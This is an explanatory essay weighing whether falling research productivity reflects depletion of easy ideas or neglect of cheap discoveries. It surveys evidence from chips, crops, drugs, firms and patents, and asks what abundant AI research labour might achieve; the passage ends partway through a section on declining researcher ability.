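# Declining research productivity and overlooked cheap discoveries: which better predicts what abundant AI research labour would do

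## What are the two pictures, and what is research productivity?

Economists attribute most long-run growth in living standards to new ideas, such as higher-yielding seeds, denser computer chips, better drugs and better ways of running a factory. Over the past century, rich countries have put far more people and money into finding such ideas, yet their economies have not grown faster. Two pictures of discovery may help explain why.

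The first picture is depletion. People make the easy discoveries early and the remaining ones take more work, so a steady pace of progress requires more and more researchers. The second picture is neglect. Many valuable discoveries would take little work now, but nobody pursues them because attention, money and rewards go elsewhere.

The standard reference for depletion among economists is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared research effort with results in chips, crops, medicine and individual firms, and found progress per unit of effort falling in almost every case. Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon brought related arguments to a wider public, and Cowen and Southwood (2019) recount the history of those arguments in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*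 blamed slow growth on America having eaten "all the low-hanging fruit". Gordon argued that the inventions of the industrial age were unique in their benefits and that nothing later would match them. The three accounts differ in their outlook for growth. Cowen says in his subtitle that America will eventually feel better, Gordon is gloomier, and Bloom and colleagues do not forecast stagnation, since in their account growth can stay steady as long as research effort keeps rising.

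The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, by contrast, disputes that ideas are running out. In *Ideas aren't getting harder to find* (2022), he points out that old ideas look obvious once somebody has explained them and new ones always look obscure, so people in any period would feel that the easy work had just ended. Physicists in the 1890s expected little more than extra decimal places, and in 1873 a surgeon wrote that surgery had nearly reached its final limits. This is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but a weaker objection to Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort rather than researchers' impressions of their field. The physics that came after the 1890s may also have taken a lot of effort. Mastroianni also fears that the belief could be self-fulfilling, because people only look for discoveries they think are there.

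Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues that a field such as medicine can neglect a large, visible gain if nobody able to pursue it would earn money, citations or prestige by doing so. Reformers of science funding make the more practical complaint that grant committees and academic careers reward safe work.

If AI systems can do the work of researchers, research labour could quickly become abundant. How soon it would produce a technology that gives its first holder a decisive advantage, for instance in weapons or computing, depends partly on how many cheap discoveries are left to make. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) describes possibilities ranging from billions of virtual research assistants that raise growth sharply to one more great invention that keeps the American economy growing at its usual 2% a year.

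### Measuring output and effort

To say that discovery has become harder, one needs a measure of what research produces and a measure of what goes into it.

For a single field, the output can be something physical, such as transistors per chip or bushels per acre. For a whole economy, economists mostly use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and serves as a rough measure of technology. Nobody observes TFP directly, so statisticians calculate its growth by taking the growth in output and subtracting the part that growth in the inputs can account for. In an example from Cowen and Southwood, output grows by ten and land, labour and capital contribute three each, which leaves one for TFP. Any error in estimating the inputs' contributions therefore becomes an error in TFP growth.

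The residual is also an imperfect measure of discovery. A new painkiller that gets people back to work raises output, but the gain appears in the statistics as extra labour. A consultant who teaches ordinary management practices to a badly run firm raises TFP without discovering anything. An invention can affect TFP only once firms adopt it, which may take decades.

Bloom and colleagues measure research input as the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. A headcount of scientists would leave out equipment and materials, and would count a brilliant researcher the same as a mediocre one. Under their measure, a laboratory that spends $50 million a year when the skilled wage is $100,000 counts as 500 effective researchers, even if it employs 200 people and spends the rest of its budget on machines. Less able recruits earn less,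 so they add less to the total. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods in this area, that even after dividing by wages, the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one.

Research productivity is progress per unit of research effort, usually measured as a growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If 100 effective researchers improve technology by 2% a year, research productivity is 0.02 percentage points a year per researcher.

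Because research productivity is measured using percentage growth, it can fall even when the same number of researchers makes the same absolute improvement. Suppose a team of plant breeders raises corn yields from 100 bushels an acre to 102, and decades later a team of the same size raises them from 200 to 202. Both teams add two bushels, but growth falls from 2% to 1%, so research productivity halves. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. They chose the percentage because many growth models assume that a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed percentage growth rate forever, and they wanted to test that assumption.

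### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. The version in this debate goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

- A is the level of technology, such as TFP or the density of chips.
- S is the effective number of researchers.
- α is a constant that sets the scale, that is, how much growth one researcher produces when A equals 1.
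- β is the diminishing-returns parameter: how fast research productivity falls as technology advances.
- λ is the duplication parameter: how much extra effort is lost to overlap, where 1 means no loss.

Suppose 100 researchers produce growth of 2% a year in a field where A is 1, β is 3 and λ is 1. Once technology has doubled, A^(−3) has fallen to one eighth, so the same 100 researchers produce growth of only 0.25% a year. Restoring 2% growth would take 800 researchers. If β were 0.2, it would take only about 115.

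Those two values of β are close to real estimates. Bloom and colleagues put β above 3 for the American economy as a whole and at 0.2 for chips, which means that diminishing returns are much milder in chips. Research productivity in chips has still fallen by about 7% a year, faster than in the economy at large, because chip technology has advanced so quickly. When λ is 1, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of technology, and chip density has grown by about 35% a year.

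In the corn example, β equals 1, so a fixed staff adds the same absolute amount each year. When β is below 1, as it is for chips, the absolute gain per researcher rises even while research productivity, as economists define it, falls. The absolute gain per researcher also falls only when β is above 1. That fall is much closer to what most people have in mind when they hear that ideas are getting harder to find.

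Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 in their main results and test 3/4 as an alternative. With the lower value, the example above would require 1,600 researchers instead of 800 once technology had doubled. They argue that the choice changes the size of the decline but not its direction, which seems right for a historical trend. They also allow that duplication could well matter if research doubled within a single year. A sudden increase in AI labour would be a more extreme case, so λ could matter a great deal there even though it is secondary for the historical trend. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort.

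### Three kinds of neglect

The equation relates total effort to total progress but leaves out where the effort goes, so it has no term for neglect. A cheap, valuable discovery can remain unmade for quite different reasons. Suppose, for example, that an old heartburn tablet, long out of patent, also slows hearing loss.

Perhaps nobody has noticed the clue because it is spread across two sets of papers, one on the stomach and one on the inner ear, and no one reads both.

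In other cases, somebody has noticed but cannot act. A nurse in a hearing clinic might see that patients on the tablet do better than other patients, but have no budget or authority to run a trial and little influence with the people who do.

Those who could act may also have nothing to gain. A drug company has the money and staff for a trial, but any rival could sell the same tablet the day after the results came out. Economists call this a missing market, meaning a class of inventions that no firm can profit from because it cannot stop others from copying them. A university scientist might also have little reason to run the trial if testing an old drug does little for a career.

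Better search tools would help with the unread papers, but they would not help the nurse, who already knows, or the company, which would still lose money.

### A list of 100 discoveries

A field can suffer from both depletion and neglect, though people often argue as if one had to choose between them. For example, a field might have 100 possible discoveries, all equally valuable, ordered from least to most research effort required. Researchers might have worked their way up to number 60 but skipped ten along the way.

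| Entries | Cost of each, in researcher-years | Made | Passed over | Still ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 21–30 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 31–40 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 41–50 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 51–60 | 32 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 61–70 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 71–80 | 128 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 81–90 | 256 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 91–100 | 512 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An economist who tracks this field will correctly find that the labour needed for a discovery doubles with every ten entries. A critic who says researchers have missed easy discoveries will also be right, since the ten missing entries would take 62 researcher-years altogether, less than the 64 needed for number 61 alone. The economist would find the same doubling if researchers had missed nothing. Depletion and neglect can therefore occur together. Falling research productivity doesn't count against neglect, nor does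 a handful of overlooked easy discoveries count against depletion.

In real fields, the list of possible discoveries grows as discoveries are made, and some of the new entries take little work. The physicists Mastroianni quotes from the 1890s were wrong because they could not see how much of the list lay ahead. Research productivity may therefore fall within each field while new fields keep opening, as semiconductors did after steam and electricity. To account for this possibility, Bloom and colleagues looked at the whole American economy, where gains from new fields also count. They found that research productivity had still fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, so new fields have evidently not opened fast enough to keep it steady.

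### Ten times the labour

Suppose the imagined field employs 64 researchers, who together make one discovery a year at its current stage. Now suppose it employs 640, and assume for the moment that no two duplicate each other's work.

If depletion is the only thing at work, and there are no missing entries to go back for, the larger staff makes ten discoveries in the first year. The pace then drops to five a year for two years and to two and a half a year for the next four. After seven years it is down to one and a quarter a year, barely above the small staff's starting pace. By then the larger staff has made thirty discoveries, where the original 64 people would have made seven. Keeping up the first year's pace would take a workforce that kept doubling. Duplication would reduce output from the start, because with λ at 3/4, ten times the researchers produce only about 5.6 times the progress.

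With the ten missing entries back on the list, 640 researchers could work through them in about five weeks. The original 64 could do so in a year, making ten discoveries instead of the current one. Someone who believes that discoveries are being neglected should therefore expect large gains from redirecting research, even without new labour.

How much the new labour adds depends on why the entries are missing. If nobody had noticed them, many more readers with time to search widely should find some. If the people who noticed them had no money or authority, 576 newcomers in the same position will change nothing. If nobody stood to gain from them, newcomers with the same incentives will pursue number 61, like everyone before them, unless labour becomes so cheap that someone does the work for no reward. Even in the best case, the gain comes only once. Its size depends on how many entries are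 missing. The ten in this example is an arbitrary figure, and much of the real disagreement is about that number.

The example also counts only researchers' time. Jones stresses "weak links", the steps that hold up a process however fast the other steps become. In research, a weak link might be a machine, a field season or a clinical trial. If number 61 requires following patients for four years, 640 researchers will wait four years for it, just as 64 would.

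## How much more research does the same progress now take in chips, crops and medicine?

Nobody can list a real field's possible discoveries in advance and count how many have been made, so Bloom and colleagues measured how research productivity had changed in technologies with long records of both progress and research spending. They studied computer chips, four American crops and several areas of medicine, then compared the results with those for individual firms and for the American economy as a whole.

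"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" studies single technologies because national totals can't show whether research productivity has fallen for each product. In the late 1990s, several economists pointed out that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, so a growing research workforce might spread out, leaving the same number of people working on each one. Research productivity could then stay constant for every product while the national research budget rose sharply. Following the research behind a single product tests this explanation.

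The table lists the main estimates from Bloom and colleagues. They give no β for medicine because they measure medical progress in drugs or years of life rather than as percentage growth, so the value of β would depend on the units.

| Case | Period | Change in research productivity, per year | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
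| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | rising | −0.9 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 |
| Wheat, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
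| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – |
| All cancers, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 | – |
| All cancers, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.7% | 12 | – |
| Breast cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | −6.1% | 11 | – |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | 7 | – |
| Heart disease, per publication | 1968–2011 | −3.7% | 19 | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | – |
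| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |
| Whole American economy | 1930–2015 | about −5% | 13 | about 3 |

### Chips

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Because the rate of progress has been steady, any growth in research effort means a fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues counted the research and development (R&D) spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers, and found that the same doubling took more than 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

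The figure of 18 depends heavily on which firms one counts. Counting a narrow group of companies gives a rise in research effort of only 8-fold, while counting Intel alone, or Intel and its rival AMD, gives about 350-fold. That higher figure isn't very informative, because Intel was young in 1971 and its research budget grew from almost nothing. But even an 8-fold rise means that research effort grew by about 5% a year while progress got no faster.

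The science blog Nintil reworked the same data to see whether Intel was responsible for the result. Between 1996 and 2015 Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold and AMD's only 2.4-fold, yet from 2016 AMD's processors improved about sixfold on a standard speed test and Intel's only 1.5-fold. Perhaps Intel had become worse at research and chips had not become much harder to improve. However, AMD had the advantage of following a leader, and it outsources its chip manufacturing to TSMC, a Taiwanese company.

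Nintil left out the chip designers and counted only TSMC and the equipment suppliers, whose work is to fit more transistors into less space. Their spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8-fold after dividing by wages. Nintil considers this similar to the lowest estimate from Bloom and colleagues, but that estimate covers 43 years. Research effort in Nintil's group grew by about 11% a year, more than twice as fast as in that estimate. Even without Intel, the figures don't support the idea that research productivity stayed constant.

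A more basic complaint is that transistor density is only one measure of a chip. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence* cites an essay by Henry Kressel, who agrees that each doubling has become harder but points out that research now also serves other goals, such as lower energy use. Some of the 18-fold rise in research effort probably went into such improvements. But progress in density has slowed less than progress on several other measures, including the speed at which a chip runs a single task. The decline in research productivity would have looked worse if Bloom and colleagues had tracked speed.

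### Why chips have such a small β

Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of the technology. For chips that is 7 divided by 35, or 0.2. For the economy it is about 5 divided by 1.5, or a little over 3.

Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. With β at 0.2, each doubling lowered research productivity by only 13%, but over 21 doublings that compounds to an 18-fold fall. American TFP only about tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, a little over one and a half doublings, but research productivity fell roughly tenfold with each full doubling.

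Chips advanced so far because research on them grew so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand from almost every industry made it worth adding researchers despite the falling return on each. In their model, steady growth requires research effort to grow at β times the growth rate of the technology. With moderate growth in research, a field can therefore advance very fast if its β is small, but only slowly if its β is large. They offer the speed of aircraft as a possible example of a large β.

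The difference matters a great deal if research labour becomes abundant. If chips and the wider economy each got ten times as many researchers overnight, with no duplication or bottlenecks, growth would jump tenfold in both and then decline as the technology advanced. By the time growth had fallen back to its old rate, chip density would have improved 100,000-fold, if physics allowed it, while TFP would have little more than doubled.

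### Crops

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by yield per acre. They measured research effort in two ways. The narrow version counts only research on better seeds, such as crossbreeding and genetic modification. The broad version adds research on protecting crops from threats such as insects and weeds.

Seed research on corn rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields grew by an average of roughly 1.5% a year. Research productivity fell by 9.9% a year, or about fiftyfold over the four decades. The increase in research accounts for only a 23-fold fall, so yield growth must also have slowed to less than half its starting rate.

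The broad version gives a milder decline for corn, soybeans and wheat, and a small improvement of 1.3% a year for cotton, the one clear exception in the table. Both versions use the same yields and differ only in what they count as research. Spending on seeds grew much faster than spending on crop protection, so counting only seed research gives the steepest decline.

Clancy gives a simplified example using a still broader measure of research. In it, American agricultural research as a whole stays roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rise from about 100 bushels an acre to about 150 in fairly even yearly steps. Annual growth slows from 1.5% to 1%. That implies a β of 1, far below the 7.2 that Bloom and colleagues obtain from seed research alone.

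Neither figure is obviously the right one. Farm research covers livestock and much else besides corn, so the total may hide a real increase in corn research. Seed companies have spent heavily on traits such as tolerance to weedkillers, which save farmers work but don't necessarily raise yields, so some of the 23-fold increase probably produced benefits that yields don't measure. Research productivity does seem to have declined in percentage terms, because Clancy also reports a slowdown in broader measures of American farm productivity that a changing climate or more pests cannot easily explain. The size of β for crops is much less certain.

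### Medicine

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured output in two ways. The first was the number of new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that regulators had not approved before. The second was the years of life saved as fewer people die of cancer or heart disease. They compared the years saved with the number of scientific publications on each disease, and separately with the number of clinical trials.

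Years of life are an absolute measure, unlike percentage growth, so a fall in years saved per trial means each trial delivers less than it used to.

It is hard to say how much medical research productivity has fallen. For all cancers together, it halves every 12 years if one counts trials, but barely declines, halving every 116 years, if one counts publications. The number of trials grew much faster than the number of publications, and a trial isn't a standard unit of work, since it may enrol 30 patients or 3,000. Deaths from cancer and heart disease also fall when people stop smoking, which has little to do with the number of trials in a given year. The results for breast cancer and heart disease are more reliable, because research productivity falls quickly on both measures.

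The cancer figures include another exception, since research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it began to fall. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may become easier to find at first and harder later. On the imaginary list of 100 discoveries, this would happen if an early finding added a batch of easy new entries and researchers then worked through them.

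### Eroom's law

Drug development has an even longer record of decline. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine years. Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this pattern Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards. The decline is steeper than the 3.5% a year that Bloom and colleagues found for new drugs, probably in part because their series starts in 1970 and because they divide spending by skilled wages, which have risen faster than prices.

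The number of approvals did not fall over those sixty years, but spending per drug climbed. Scannell points out in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that many individual steps in research became dramatically cheaper over the same period, including DNA sequencing and the automated testing of compounds. Approvals per dollar fell despite these lower costs.

The 2012 paper proposed four causes, one of which it called the "better than the Beatles" problem. New drugs must compete with old ones, much as new pop songs would have to compete with the Beatles if the old recordings were free and nobody ever tired of them. Old drugs remain effective after their patents expire, and copies then often sell for about a tenth of the original price.

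Another cause is regulatory caution. After a drug harms people, officials demand more evidence of safety, and they seldom relax the demand. Companies also tended to spend too freely on extra staff and projects, because reaching the market first had paid well in the past. Finally, they relied too much on basic biology and brute-force screening, testing huge numbers of compounds against molecular targets, although this did little to raise the odds that a drug would work in patients.

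In a later essay, Scannell attributes the decline mainly to the success of older drugs. In 1994 about a third of American prescriptions were for cheap generics, and the share has since passed 90%. Doctors already have good, inexpensive treatments for many common conditions, so companies have moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has a poor record. Laboratory and animal tests for these diseases are bad at predicting what will happen in people. Scannell argues that better predictions generally help more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many drug candidates.

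On this account, depletion explains only part of the fall in approvals per dollar. Companies may not pursue a promising idea for a new antidepressant because the old ones are so cheap, even if the idea was no harder to find than earlier ones. Scannell adds that there are plenty of unexploited biological targets and a practically unlimited number of possible compounds. But researchers lack a reliable way to tell which of them will help a patient.

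The long decline stopped around 2010, and a modest recovery followed. Approvals roughly doubled from between 20 and 30 a year. The FDA, the American drug regulator, counts 46 novel drugs in 2025, against an average of 38 a year since 2007. *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives 50 for 2024. About half of the 2025 approvals were for rare diseases, where genetics often reveals a simple cause and laboratory models work better. Each of these drugs can help only a small number of people, so a count of approvals overstates the recovery in medical benefit.

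Drug development costs have not come down. The consultancy Deloitte estimates, as reported by IntuitionLabs, that the 20 largest drug companies spent an average of $2.23 billion on research per approved drug in 2024 and $2.67 billion in 2025. One year's change is weak evidence of a trend, since a few more or fewer approvals can move the average. Despite the higher cost, the companies' forecast returns rose to 7% in 2025, a third straight year of improvement, so they evidently expect the new drugs to earn enough to cover it.

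### The whole economy

For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by average TFP growth in each decade. They measured research effort by dividing national investment in "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Most of this investment is R&D, but it also includes software, music, books and films, so it is a rather loose measure of research.

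Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, which accounts for most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity. Slower TFP growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than two. Research productivity rose slightly in the 1990s, because TFP growth recovered by more than research effort rose, but it still fell by a factor of eight between the 1960s and the 2000s.

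At this rate, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same pace. If research effort grew more slowly, economic growth could slow too. Bloom and colleagues think this may have contributed to the weak productivity growth in the years before their paper.

Both sides of the calculation are open to question. TFP can rise without any discovery when workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones. American firms also use ideas from abroad, so American research is only part of the input. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that reasonable corrections would not change the basic pattern. They are probably right about the direction of the trend, because it would take very large errors to cancel out a 23-fold rise in effort. The exact figure of 41 is less reliable, as is the β of about 3 that goes with it.

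Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that research productivity could be falling in every existing product line but holding steady in research that creates entirely new ones, if all the extra researchers had gone into the existing lines. They consider this unlikely, since a growing research workforce would have no reason to avoid the one kind of work whose returns were holding up. Their answer assumes that researchers go where the returns are. People who believe that researchers neglect valuable work reject this assumption, so they have more reason to take the possibility seriously.

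### Firms in the United States, Germany and China

Chips, crops and medicine might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded American firms from 1980 onwards. They used growth in a firm's sales, market value, workforce or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas, and compared it with the firm's R&D spending. Among the 469 firms whose sales they could track for three decades, research productivity fell ninefold on average. It rose in about 12% of them and stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5%.

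This is weaker evidence than the case studies. A firm's sales can grow because it enters a larger market, without any new technology. Bloom and colleagues also dropped any decade in which a firm shrank. When they kept those decades and counted growth in them as 1%, the sample grew to 986 firms and research productivity still fell eightfold. This check does not account for firms slowing down as they mature, and firms often attract attention during a burst of growth that cannot last. Scannell warns that in studies of drug companies, the successful ones drift back towards the average, so their research appears to deteriorate even if the industry's does not.

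Some economists dispute the whole conclusion. Julian Alston and Philip Pardey published a critique in 2022, and in *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), Ando, Bessen and Wang estimate that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s.

The American pattern also appears in Germany. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the same method to a survey of German firms that covers many small businesses as well as large ones. Research productivity fell by between 2.4% and 7.8% a year, depending on the measure of output. The average decline was 5.2%, enough to halve productivity about every 14 years, which is very close to the American figure. The decline came mainly from larger firms with big research budgets. Of the survey's 64,902 firms, only 230 to 1,317 answered often enough to be used for each measure,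 and the method again leaves out decades in which a firm shrank.

Boeing and Hünermund also studied listed Chinese firms between 2001 and 2019, and found that their research productivity fell much faster, by about 24% a year. These firms are the nearest case here to a sudden abundance of research labour, because they expanded their research effort by more than 20% a year, but their output grew no faster. However, the Chinese economy was slowing in the 2010s, and many of the firms were new to research, with the share doing any rising from 40% in the first decade to 91% in the second. By the late 2010s the decline had eased to 7.3% a year, and Boeing and Hünermund caution against projecting the earlier rate forward.

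## Do the figures show that ideas are scarcer, or that something else has changed?

Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress takes far more research than it used to. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, points out that they measured how much growth each researcher delivers, and that scarcer ideas are only one possible explanation for the decline. Some critics think the decline comes largely from measuring progress in percentages. Others accept the measure but blame less able researchers, badly distributed research budgets, or markets that no longer reward innovators.

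### Percentages and absolute gains

Because Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, a team of breeders that adds two bushels an acre to corn yields every year appears to become less productive. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that whole economies grow in the same way, with TFP rising by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested this in *Is Growth Additive?* on American data going back to 1890. They found that if TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was growth of 2.5% a year at first, 1.25% after forty years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after sixty.

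An exponential curve and a straight line were fitted to total factor productivity (TFP) from 1947 to 1983, then extended to 2019. Actual TFP fell well below the exponential curve, which is the productivity slowdown, but stayed close to the straight line. A comparison of ten-year forecasts did not clearly favour either model before about 1960, but by 2022 it gave the linear model almost all the weight. In data for 23 countries, the exponential model's forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the linear model's.

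The line's slope has changed over time, though. Philippon finds breaks in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. According to Callum Jones and colleagues, the yearly increase more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950. Over a long enough period, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks much like an exponential curve. A commenter in an online forum thread, *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, cites a critique which concluded that exponentials fit the longer run better, and that the straight line's advantage in recent data has more to do with assumptions about random error. Callum Jones and colleagues got similar results under several alternative assumptions. They claim only that the line is a useful approximation, and they accept that a gently curving path might fit as well.

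Switching to absolute gains makes the decline smaller for the whole economy but doesn't remove it. American TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the 41-fold fall in research productivity becomes a fall of about 14-fold. The medical figures are already absolute, because they count drugs and years of life. For chips, the switch reverses the result. Research effort rose 18-fold, but the density added each year rose about two-million-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold.

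Callum Jones and colleagues also suggest that β for the whole economy is close to 1, well below the 3 that Bloom and colleagues estimate. In the standard equation, constant yearly steps with β at 1 require constant research effort, yet measured effort has risen 23-fold. They would have to argue that the measurements are wrong, and they do argue that formal R&D spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity. If tinkering on the factory floor shrank as corporate laboratories grew, total effort may have risen by much less than 23-fold, but this is hard to check without records of the tinkering.

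Percentages also don't show how much the gains are worth. One percent of American output is worth far more today than in 1930, so research can pay well even while research productivity falls. Ritter cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each dollar of federal non-defence research adds $2 to $5 to GDP over three decades. The larger economy also explains how returns to manufacturing research can rise, as Ando, Bessen and Wang report, while research productivity falls.

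### Patents per research dollar

Another approach is to count ideas directly instead of inferring them from growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links Census Bureau records of American private employers between 1977 and 2021 to the patents those firms received. It uses these data to study the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth, and tests four possible meanings of "harder to find".

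| If ideas were getting harder to find | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms would get fewer patents per research dollar | Patents per dollar rose about 1.5-fold across all firms with research data, but fell among listed firms |
| Extra research at a given firm would add fewer patents | The elasticity of patents to research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48 |
| The average firm would patent less, after allowing for its research effort | A clear decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the test |
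| Patents would have a weaker link to growth | The link grew stronger: patent growth 10 points faster went with 1.2 points of extra growth in sales per worker at the start, and 3.7 points at the end |

The elasticity is the percentage by which a firm's patents rise when its research spending rises by 1%. At 0.26, doubling the budget goes with about 20% more patents, and at 0.48 with about 40% more. Returns within a firm still diminish, but less steeply than in the late 1970s. These are correlations, and a firm that stumbles on a promising technology may increase both its spending and its patenting. But such lucky finds would have to grow larger over time to produce a rising elasticity.

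The result for listed firms helps explain the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues, whose evidence on American firms came from listed companies and manufacturers. Listed companies' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from more than 70% to 12%, as firms in software, telecommunications and professional services gained share. A study that follows only listed firms or manufacturers therefore misses a growing part of American invention.

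If patents are no harder to obtain than before and are as closely tied to growth as ever, more research should have brought faster growth. Fort and colleagues find that the shortfall is in the part of growth unrelated to a firm's own patents. That part rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to about its late-1970s level, though some of the peak comes from a change in the data, because the census of finance first became available in 1992. They suspect that firms now benefit less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at shutting out rivals. But firms would also benefit less if new ideas had become narrower and less useful outside the company that produced them, which is close to what many people mean by scarcity.

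Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and a more lenient patent office would raise patents per dollar even if firms had no more ideas than before. Fort and colleagues deal with differences in patent quality fairly well by also counting breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, and citations from other firms. Both counts per research dollar were higher at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet and then dropped sharply. If firms had just begun patenting trivial things, the link between patents and growth should also have weakened.

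Their caveat that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth, and may have become harder to find, is more difficult to answer. They acknowledge that the steady link between patents and growth eases this worry only somewhat. The third test is also less reassuring than "2 of 18" sounds, because one of the two declines appears in the most conventional version, which compares patents granted with R&D spending.

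The choice of units matters here too. Suppose 100 researchers produce ten patents every year. That is 10% growth when the total stock is 100 patents, but 1% when it is 1,000. Fort and colleagues would record constant research productivity, Bloom and colleagues would record a tenfold fall, and both would be right. In the standard equation, rising patents per dollar count against a β above 1 but are compatible with any value below 1, including the 0.2 for chips. Steady percentage growth could therefore still require more researchers every year. Fort and colleagues recognise the distinction, and add that the growth rate of the national patent stock has risen over the period, with large swings.

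### Less disruptive papers and patents

A patent count also doesn't show whether research changes direction as often as it once did. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to measure how disruptive millions of papers and patents were. A work scores high if later authors cite it without citing the older works it drew on, which suggests that it has replaced them, and low if they cite the older works as well. Average scores fell steeply between 1945 and 2010.

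In an interview for Marketplace's *Disruptive advancements in science are slowing new report shows* (2023), Funk described the decline as "more or less everywhere" and found that surprising. Fields began at different times and would presumably run out of easy discoveries at different times, so something all fields share, such as changing citation habits or career pressures, would explain a simultaneous decline more easily than depletion alone.

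Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that the decline is largely an artefact of missing data. A work with no recorded references automatically gets the highest possible score, because no later work can be counted as citing its references. Such works are more common among older records, often because the database failed to capture their reference lists. When Holst and colleagues removed them, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains even with Holst and colleagues' data and exclusions. They also objected that those data contained far more works without references than the original dataset.

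The size of the decline is still disputed, and both sides may be partly right, since a decline can be statistically significant and still be much smaller than first reported. Even the original result was a decline in the average. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of publications grew enormously. Because the research workforce also grew much larger, the number of such works per researcher fell, but that would also happen if the added researchers mostly did routine work.

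### Researchers, budgets and markets

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a post on a progress forum, disputes how Bloom and colleagues explain falling research productivity. Their model has one parameter, β, for how much harder ideas become to find, another for the returns to adding researchers, and a third for how much each idea raises output. Many combinations of the three would fit the same history, but Bloom and colleagues fix the other two and attribute the whole gap to β. The post compares this to a driver who notices that the car needs more fuel to gain speed and blames the engine without checking whether the road goes uphill.

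The objection is fair, but it isn't enough on its own to show that β is zero. If β were zero and the other parameters stayed the same, a 23-fold increase in research should have produced faster growth, unless the additional researchers contributed nothing. Something else must have got steadily worse if ideas are as plentiful as ever.

One possible explanation is that the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Research's share of the labour force roughly tripled over that time, largely because many more people went to college. If the most able people were already going to college, the newcomers would have lowered the average.

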